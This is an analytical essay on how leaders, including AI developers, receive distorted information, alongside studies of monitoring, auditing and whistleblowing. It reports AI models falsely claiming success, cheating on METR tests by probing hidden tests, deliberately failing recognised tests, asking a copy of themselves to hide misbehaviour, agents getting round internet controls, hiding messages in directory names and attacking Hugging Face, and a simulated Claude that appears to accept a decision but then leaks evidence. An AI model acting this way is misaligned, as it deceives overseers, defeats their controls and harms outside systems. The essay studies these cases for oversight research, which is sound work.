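People's estimates of their own gains from AI remain suspect. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median respondent said it tripled their speed, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Nobody measured the true gains of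 the other respondents, so the survey can't show how far off the typical answer was.

This matters to AI developers because they want to know how much AI is speeding up their own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that the latest model had roughly quadrupled their output. But in its risk report that August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

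Both figures could be right. If coding takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project still takes 70 per cent as long as before, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast. In any case, the risk report did not just give the most flattering number available.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The index was 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rater that misclassifies human-led work as Claude-led can greatly inflate such an index. Suppose Claude led 10 per cent of the work, and the rater classified all of that correctly but also labelled 15 per cent of the remaining work as Claude-led. The index would be 23.5 per cent.

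The February figure makes an error of this size less likely. A rater that made so many mistakes in February would have produced an index of at least 15 per cent, even if Claude had led nothing. So most of the rise is probably real if the raters' standards stayed the same from February to August, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether they did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. If so, outsiders have to rely on developers' reports about themselves.

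### When the model reports on its own work

Developers train a chat model partly by asking people to compare its answers and adjusting it to give more of the kind those people prefer. People who can't tell which answer is correct may well choose the one that agrees with them or sounds more confident, and training then makes such answers more common. This can unintentionally produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

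A model can also falsely claim to have finished a job. Researchers placed six models in a simulated office where another AI refused to do a small task they needed. When the models had no way to report failure, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the task was done, while the other four never did. Once the researchers added an option to report failure, Grok stopped making false claims and Gemini made one in 30 conversations.

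The models had also been warned that they would lose the account if the task wasn't completed. Without that warning, Gemini made only five false claims in 30 conversations, even though it still had no way to report failure, while Grok made them at about the same rate as before. Gemini behaved somewhat like a colonel who lies because he might lose his command. The researchers designed the office to provoke this behaviour, so their figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

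Cheating on tests has already made one model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it had caught Sol cheating.

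| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheating can change the result. A model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure and 80 per cent if she counts it as success. If she discards the attempts in which it cheated, the rate is 60 per cent, but it is based on only five tasks.

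None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure underrates the model. But the tester may also have missed some cheating, in which case even the tester's lowest figure is too high. An executive who saw only the share of tests passed would get the highest figure, even though nobody on her staff had altered it.

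METR, the outside tester, did not treat any of its three estimates as robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which the company had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but adds that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

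A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of a set of tasks, but it recognises 40 per cent of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will score 48 per cent, and its developer can't tell from the score how many failures were deliberate. Cheating on other tasks could raise the score again, so even a believable score could contain two large errors that cancel out.

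A model that recognises it is taking a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is. METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a general can't easily tell whether a colonel who never sends bad news has none to report or is withholding it.

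### Is a model a yes man?

John Wentworth compares flattering models to flattering courtiers in the essay *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*. He argues that just as many users prefer models that praise their ideas, presidents and chief executives tend over the years to keep the people who agree with them and let the others go, and eventually lose touch with reality. His main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine, though the evidence that Putin was badly advised is only moderate.

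One reader objected in the comments that a chief executive's profit and market share figures keep him in touch with reality, whereas somebody alone with a chatbot can drift much further from it. Another replied that a dictator, unlike a lonely crank, can have people rearrange the world to suit his beliefs. The first reader is probably right about products on sale. But customers never see a model that its developer uses only internally, so their complaints can't correct the developer's opinion of it.

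A language model also has no career. The officer in Prendergast's account repeats his superior's opinion because he has worked out that doing so will earn him a bonus. A language model can do the same without any such reasoning, because training has already favoured the answers that people approve of. The two cases are similar in what gets rewarded but differ in motive, so a remedy that works by giving people secure jobs would do nothing for a language model.

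Copies of one model probably share the same bias, which makes them worse advisers than a group of people in one way. If ten human advisers each flatter a leader 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do so on the same question is about 3 per cent. If ten copies of a model flatter her at the same rate but always respond alike, the chance is 70 per cent. But a user can put the same question to a fresh copy without revealing which answer she hopes for, while a leader can't make a human adviser forget what she has already told him.

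AI systems have been sycophantic, falsely claimed success and cheated on tests. The idea that this has led the heads of an AI developer to overrate their own systems so far rests only on an analogy with dictators misled by yes men.

### Why did OpenAI learn so late what its agents had done?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that can take actions such as running programs) broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and got round controls meant to keep them off the internet.

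The warnings had begun in May, when agents used Artifactory, a tool that stores software, to leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late June they found a flaw in Artifactory that let them gain control of it. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged this activity on 27 June, but the run continued. OpenAI took Artifactory offline only after it failed on 4 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

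By then, OpenAI had stopped the agents from posting messages, but the agents got round this by creating directories with messages as their names, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July, having found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers only when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part and some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly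 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The alert in June shows that OpenAI was watching. The accounts of the incident contain no sign that its staff filtered the news, which would mean that somebody understood the danger and told superiors less than they knew. OpenAI's inquiry on 16 July also counts against filtering, because a company that knew its agents were responsible would be unlikely to have drawn attention to itself by asking. However, the people who asked may not have been the people who had seen the warnings.

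A third explanation is that employees saw the warning and honestly misjudged it. SentiSense's *OpenAI publishes a 37-page report on the AI agents* says on-call staff reviewed the June alert and decided not to act. SentiSense only summarises other reports, but its claim fits CyberScoop's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

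Sensible people could ignore such an alert if most alarms were false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a monitoring tool watches 10,000 runs, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless runs, or about 100. Only nine of the 109 alarms are real, so employees who dismiss every alarm will be right about eleven times out of twelve. The tool's actual rate of false alarms would help to show how reasonable it was to ignore the alert.

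OpenAI did not recognise the break-in at Hugging Face while it was going on, so the most likely explanation is a misjudged warning combined with gaps in monitoring. But an honest mistake on the night shift can leave leaders as badly informed as a lie. To tell whether filtering also played a part, we would need to know what, if anything, OpenAI's senior managers heard about the alert in June.

The outside investigation does little to answer that. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had asked them to look only at that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So the account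 of the warnings OpenAI missed in June comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### Bad news that reached the top

Unwelcome results do sometimes reach leaders. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it in internal tests. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Axios notes, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

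These cases show that developers' staff don't suppress all bad news, but the cases are weak evidence about how much of it reaches executives. They came after an embarrassing public incident, when executives were probably asking for bad news and employees had less to fear from reporting it. The public is also more likely to hear of a bad result that stopped a launch than of one that never left the testing team.

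AI models sometimes give leaders unwelcome news. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the role of Atlas, an assistant in the company's safety team. Atlas discovered that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test and wrote to a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead.

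Atlas told the fictional Amodei that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. Unlike a yes man, Atlas didn't drop the matter, but its reply would have led him to conclude that it had. He too had therefore received a misleading report.

The researchers had told Atlas to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and had built the scenario around a cover-up. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI company, told the Bureau that people can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, was more worried than pleased by Claude's persistence, because nobody had instructed it to leak anything. The simulation therefore shows that a model can persist with an unwelcome warning under some instructions, but not how often one would do so in a real office.

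### When rivals believe the claims

Inflated claims about AI can also mislead competitors and foreign governments. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, and critics began to question Llama 4's scores almost as soon as Meta released it. Like Khrushchev's claims about his missiles, claims about an unreleased model are harder to check, because outsiders can't test it. One example is the internal research model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

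A developer's warning that its new model is dangerous can also work as a boast, because rivals who hear it also hear how capable the model is. Shenk argues that Anthropic has an incentive to describe language models as very dangerous while presenting itself as the company best placed to deal with the danger.

Fearon's reasoning about war suggests how overconfidence could prevent developers from agreeing to slow down. If two developers' estimates of their own chances of winning a market add up to well over 100 per cent, as the Russian and Japanese estimates did before their war of 1904, there may be no division of the market that both prefer to racing for it. The same could be true of two governments competing for a lead in AI, although markets and leads in AI are harder to divide than territory.

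Much of this argument rests on analogy. One insider has said that Meta published misleading scores, and METR has shown how much a model's cheating can inflate an estimate of its capabilities. It is a guess, based on arms races, that a rival has taken more risks because it believed such a figure.

The analogy may also mislead in one respect. A general who overestimates her army is more likely to start a war, but a developer that overestimates its lead may think it has time for longer safety tests. The greater danger may be that a rival believes the inflated claim, thinks it has fallen behind, and cuts its own tests short to catch up.

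## What helps a leader learn the truth?

A general who distrusts her staff's reports can test the brigades independently of her staff, consult people who do not depend on one another, protect officers who bring bad news, or invite outsiders to inspect. These remedies address different problems. If the vehicles have sat in a shed for a year, protecting honest colonels won't help, because no colonel knows whether they run. Another test is mostly unnecessary if everybody already knows that the vehicles don't run but nobody dares to tell her. Before choosing a remedy, she needs to know which distortion it removes, how good the evidence is that it works, and how her subordinates could corrupt it.

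### Measuring without the reporter

The best evidence comes from air pollution reporting in China. City officials had a better chance of promotion if they met pollution targets, and their own environmental bureaus supplied the figures. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number, because nobody validated the data before it reached Beijing. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing and to public websites in real time, with deadlines at the start of 2013 and 2014. The instruments that measured PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same. If the air did not change overnight, a jump in the figures on the day of the switch had to be due to earlier misreporting by the people who used to pass them on.

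*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the later average of 99.5. Satellite measurements of haze and readings at American consulates in five Chinese cities did not jump, and the weather did not change abruptly.

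Some cities chose their own switching date, perhaps to hide the jump by switching when pollution was falling seasonally. But in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required more hours of data per day, but this did not explain the increase. Nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. That fits deliberate under-reporting of PM10, which nearly always determined the index Beijing used to judge a city, so there was little to gain by faking the other two. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found a jump in the satellite data in only one part of the sample, where it was negligible.

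Under-reporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could examine individually, 33 had clearly reported too little, and in 12 cities the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to under-report more. A minister who added 35 micrograms to every city's figure to correct for the bias would have overestimated pollution in the honest cities and still underestimated it in those that under-reported most.

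### What the officials did next

Better measurement changed what officials did as well as what they reported. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) studied 177 smaller cities that received their first air-pollution monitors in 2015. Local governments became 60 per cent more likely to act against firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor than against those further away in the same city. Satellite data suggest that each extra monitor reduced pollution across the whole city by about 3 per cent, so the improvement was probably not limited to the air around the monitors. The effect seems to have depended on the mayor being young enough for promotion, so the monitors worked by giving Beijing accurate information on which to reward officials.

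Officials also interfered with the instruments. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid. Axbard and Deng found that the readings then matched the satellite data more closely.

The cities got round this too, by buying other things from the firms they could not pay for monitoring. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), the chance that a city had given a contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but satellite measurements showed no improvement. Local officials also took less action against polluters near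 the stations. These contracts became more common only in cities whose leaders were still eligible for promotion.

By a rough calculation, collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed these contracts. Above 100 per cent, the reform would have left their figures worse than before. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* describes a similar problem in the United States, where a monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

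Factories in India had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to please them. To remove that reason, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked a random selection of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment made all these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. China's 2016 reform also used central assignment and central pay, but cities still won over their monitors, which is some reason to think the rechecking was important.

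A general could check readiness ratings by choosing two of her ten brigades by lot each year and ordering them to drive thirty miles. Suppose a colonel gains 1 from a false "ready" and loses 10 if he is caught. Any chance of inspection above 10 per cent would then deter him, and choosing two brigades in ten gives a 20 per cent chance. She should punish a colonel whose rating proves false, but not one who admitted that his brigade was unready, or she will only teach colonels to cheat on the test. The test should involve driving the vehicles because appearance can mislead inspectors: seventy vehicles that Qusay Hussein's mechanics had painted passed an inspection before anybody tried to start them.

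### Advisers who want opposite things

A general can't directly measure many of the things she needs to know, such as whether her officers can lead, so she has to ask people. Two advisers with opposite biases can tell her more than one biased adviser can.

In the army described earlier, 100 of 200 brigades have test scores, spread evenly from 0 to 100. When only the colonels report to the leader, they hide every score below about 41. A supply officer then gains access to the same records. He wants the leader to think the army is weak, so that she will buy more spare parts. An untested brigade would score 50 on average, so the colonels show her every score above 50 and the supply officer shows her every score below it. She sees all 100 scores, although neither side wanted to inform her.

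This works because the scores are verifiable. Without records, she would learn nothing from colonels who always said "ready" and a supply officer who always said "not ready". Less extreme advisers can still help when their claims can't be checked. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the standard model of cheap talk to a leader who consults two experts in turn. In the model, a second expert helps only if he leans the opposite way from the first.

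The two advisers also have to report to her separately. Suppose the test records go first to an officer who removes low scores and then to the supply officer, who removes high ones. No scores reach her, although much the same people told her everything when they reported separately. In Mahzoon's model of a chain of command, two people with strongly opposed aims can similarly block all information. He also cites Fei Li and Peter Norman, who found that adding advisers can reduce what a leader learns if, for example, they speak one after another.

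Collusion between advisers can leave the general worse off than a single adviser would. Suppose the supply officer and the colonels all answer to a chief of staff who wants good news, and he orders the supply officer to withhold the fifty scores below 50. If the general still believes that the two sides are rivals, she assumes that every silent brigade is untested and rates it at 50, but the silent brigades average only about 42. When she heard only from the colonels, she knew that silence was a bad sign.

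An army and a navy that know each other's faults may keep quiet about them without being ordered to, because both may do better that way if they expect to need the favour again.

Dictators often create several secret police forces and armies to watch one another. Saddam Hussein had many of them but still got bad information, partly because every agency feared him. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), which compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, Sheena Greitens argues that rulers who worry about coups split their security forces into rival agencies, which then gather and share intelligence less well. Dividing agencies so that they can't plot together also makes it harder for them to correct one another.

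A secret police force can also report the truth to a leader who does not want it. East Germany's Stasi sent the party leadership reports on public discontent. Erich Honecker, who led the country until October 1989, later said he paid them little attention because they contained what he could have found in the Western media. He was excusing himself after losing power, but if it was true, he discounted both the Stasi and the Western media even though these opposing sources agreed.

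### Newspapers as a check on officials

A dictator can also let journalists watch his officials. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). A dictator needs competent officials, but he can't see how well they work. A secret police force could tell him, but it might collude with the officials. It is harder for officials to collude with newspapers, but citizens read them too, and may revolt if they learn how bad the government is.

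An invented example shows why oil matters. A dictator collects 60 in taxes if nobody watches his officials and 100 if they fear exposure by a free press. But a free press also gives him a 20 per cent chance of losing everything, including any oil income.

| | Censored press | Free press | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 60 | 80% of 100 = 80 | free |
| Oil worth 200 | 260 | 80% of 300 = 240 | censored |

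Oil brings in money whether or not a dictator's officials are competent, so a dictator with oil gains relatively less from a free press and risks more. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that the press was indeed less free in countries with more oil, especially non-democratic ones, even after they allowed for lasting differences between countries. This supports the theory only indirectly, because oil money also pays for censors and buys newspapers, and the data do not show what any dictator learned from the press. A regime may also let reporters expose mayors but not ministers, in which case the dictator will learn least about the officials closest to him.

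### Protecting the person with bad news

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of such near misses from pilots, controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots did not trust the FAA, which can suspend their licences, with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before it passes anything on. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually escape a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

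The system has received well over a million reports, so the protection persuades people to write. It is harder to say how many lives the system has saved, since flying became safer for many other reasons too. The reports are also a poor measure of how often something happens, because pilots report only what they notice and choose to send, and some may write mainly to avoid a penalty.

NASA itself needed more than confidentiality. In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The accident board found that the shuttle programme had been paying for much of its own safety oversight. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost, to control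 every exception to the technical rules.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery the following month, because more foam might come loose. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, listened to their reasons and launched anyway. Discovery landed safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. On the night before Challenger's last flight, similar objections never reached the people who decided whether to launch. So NASA had become better at passing bad news upwards, but the authority to raise objections can't make a leader act on them.

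Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) tested this with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three and then chose what further information to read. Groups tended to choose material that supported the option they already preferred. A devil's advocate reduced this bias less than a member who sincerely preferred a different option did. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), sincere dissenters also prompted more original thinking than people told to argue against the group.

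Having a devil's advocate is probably still better than having none. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. But the participants' careers were not at stake. In an army, everyone knows that the devil's advocate has been assigned to disagree, which protects him but also makes him easy to ignore. To benefit from disagreement, a leader needs to appoint people who really do disagree with her and keep them in their posts.

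### Inspectors inside AI developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, makes outside audits compulsory from 2028.

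An evaluator inside a company can see the failed runs as well as the published ones, so he has a good chance of noticing if a team picked the best of five models for each benchmark. He can also tell the chief executive what he finds without going through the team that built the model. But he can't easily tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test.

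By late November 2026 the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developer's control |
| OpenAI | METR | two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests |
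| OpenAI | Goodfire | examines models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | first embedded evaluator, terms still open in October |
| Anthropic | METR | a team with employee-like access |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four pilots on 16 November. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic has also begun early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

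#### Who pays?

Anthropic pays Accenture itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, though it has discussed pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a developer with which they have other significant business. The Chinese evidence supports this argument. The cities did not pay the fees of the firms that monitored them, but contracts for other work seem to have been enough to win the firms over.

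#### Who sees the findings?

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, says that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major cuts.

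Developers have real secrets to protect, and an outsider would need some of them to judge the risk. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Apollo may publish its own conclusions and explain the limits of its access, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo publishes to support those conclusions.

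OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The selection could determine whether Apollo learns of a serious problem. Suppose ten of a hundred employees know about one. An evaluator who interviews ten people chosen at random has a 67 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If a manager who would rather keep the problem quiet chooses the ten, the chance may be zero.

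Employees also need to feel safe when they talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make an evaluator's interviews less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

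Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has chosen credible partners but has not met Altman's pledge, because the partners lack an employee's level of access. That seems right, but the pilots still improve on testing a finished model from outside, since OpenAI says that assessors can examine source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. There is no evidence yet about how well the pilots work. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court may uncover more than evaluators can, because judges can order a company to hand over documents that an evaluator can only request.

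### Why a ruler may refuse to be informed

All these remedies give somebody power over the leader. Egorov and Sonin point out that a leader who relies on another person's private information is, in effect, sharing power with that person. They use the distinction between formal and real authority drawn by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. The ruler keeps the formal authority to decide, but if she always follows her adviser, he has the real authority. If she relies on newspapers, she shares power with whoever controls or influences them.

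An evaluator's report may delay a chief executive's launch or get him fired. A dictator can be killed if a well-informed adviser betrays her.

China's rulers could accept automatic air monitors fairly easily, because a PM10 reading doesn't help anybody plan a coup, whereas an honest count of the working tanks around the capital would. Suppose an independent inspector of the army would reduce a ruler's risk of losing power through a disastrous war from 10 per cent to 4, but raise her risk of losing it in a coup from 5 per cent to 15. Her total risk would rise from about 15 per cent to about 19, so she would be safer without the inspector. Her subjects would want her to appoint him anyway, because they would be the ones killed in the war and might not mind the coup.
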